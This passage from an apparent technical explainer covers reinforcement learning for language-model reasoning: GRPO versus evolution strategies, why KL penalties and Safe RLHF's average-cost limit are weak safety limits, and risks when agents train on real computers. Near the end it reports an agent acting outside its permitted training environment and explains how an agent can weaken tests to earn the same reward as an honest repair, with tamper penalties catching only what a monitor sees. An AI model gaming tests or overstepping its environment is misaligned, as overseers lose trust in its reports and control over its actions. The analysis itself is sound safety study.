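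*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which use a different kind of exploration. They vary the model's parameters, an approach other researchers have used for robots. The algorithm makes 32 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and moves the parameters towards the better copies. After training on school mathematics, GRPO scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 scores above the original model's, though GRPO raised pass@1 more.

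This supports Yue and colleagues' finding about GRPO but is evidence against a general limit on learning from verifiable rewards, since both algorithms received the same kind of reward. Xu and colleagues' pass@64 results on AIME24 suggest the same, with 68.4% for OPEFO and 65.6% for GRPO, although the paper does not report the original model's score on that measure.

On this evidence, ordinary GRPO mostly amplifies what a model could already do, and often reduces variety. The limits of better exploration are still unknown. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result.

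### The KL penalty towards a reference model

Many versions of this training also discourage the model from moving too far from where it started. The algorithm maximises

E[ reward ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before the training and β sets the strength of the penalty. TRPO's trust region moves along with the policy, but the reference model stays the same, so this penalty applies to the total distance.

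The penalty does little to preserve variety in RLVR. Yue and colleagues found that adding it with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves the penalty out because recent work found that its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or even counterproductive.

It is also a poor substitute for a safety limit. If the penalty applies to whole answers, the best policy is

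π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β )

for an answer y to a prompt x. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001, and a faulty reward function gives that answer 1 and all others 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the harmful answer 96% of the time.

A large increase in harmful answers can produce only a small KL divergence. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the divergence is only 0.014. If the model goes from using one of two equally polite greetings 10% of the time to using it 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. The harmless change produces a divergence 125 times as large because KL divergence measures how far probabilities move, regardless of what the text does. A policy with zero divergence gives harmful answers exactly as often as the reference model.

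### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues dealt with harm directly by adding a cost limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network learns to predict people's judgements and its predictions serve as the reward. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost from the harmlessness comparisons, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The algorithm then maximises expected reward while adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on expected cost.

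Like the cost limits for robots, this one restricts only the average harm. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. The cost network can also misjudge unusual text, and optimisation may exploit those errors. The model still produces harmful answers during training, but they do little damage as long as only a scoring program processes them.

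### Agents that act on real computers

Trial actions matter more when the model is an agent that can run code, edit files or use the web. Each command takes effect immediately, before the run is scored. If the agent deletes a file, a low reward afterwards doesn't restore it.

Agents have the same exploration problems as models that generate text. When Luo and colleagues trained an agent to use tools on mathematics problems, the policy's entropy collapsed again under GRPO, and STARE raised accuracy on AIME24 from 46.8% to 53.2%. Updates can also push an agent towards behaviour it has not tried. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if the gradients of all runs are similar and the failed runs dominate, an update makes every sampled run less likely, including the successful ones. Since probabilities sum to one, behaviour that was not sampled must become more likely, although its results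 are still unknown.

Rare actions matter because training involves so many runs. Training with 64 tasks per step and eight runs per task for 5,000 steps produces 2.56 million runs. If one run in 100,000 includes a damaging command, about 26 runs will include one.

What the agent can do in practice therefore depends on the limits of its training environment, such as which files, accounts and networks it can reach. Like a shield on a robot, these limits stop only the actions that their designer foresaw or blocked by default. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had acted outside its permitted environment during training and that OpenAI had paused training with tools for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume that training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

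The reward determines which actions a model learns to repeat. If the reward depends only on whether some software passes its tests, an agent that repairs the software and one that weakens the tests receive the same reward. If only one run in a group of eight succeeds, and it does so by weakening the tests, GRPO gives every token in that run an advantage of +2.65, just as it would for an honest repair. A designer can add a penalty for tampering, but it applies only to tampering that a monitor detects.

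Recovery is also limited to the sandbox. The designer can restore its files after every run, but cannot take back a message that the agent has sent to someone outside it.
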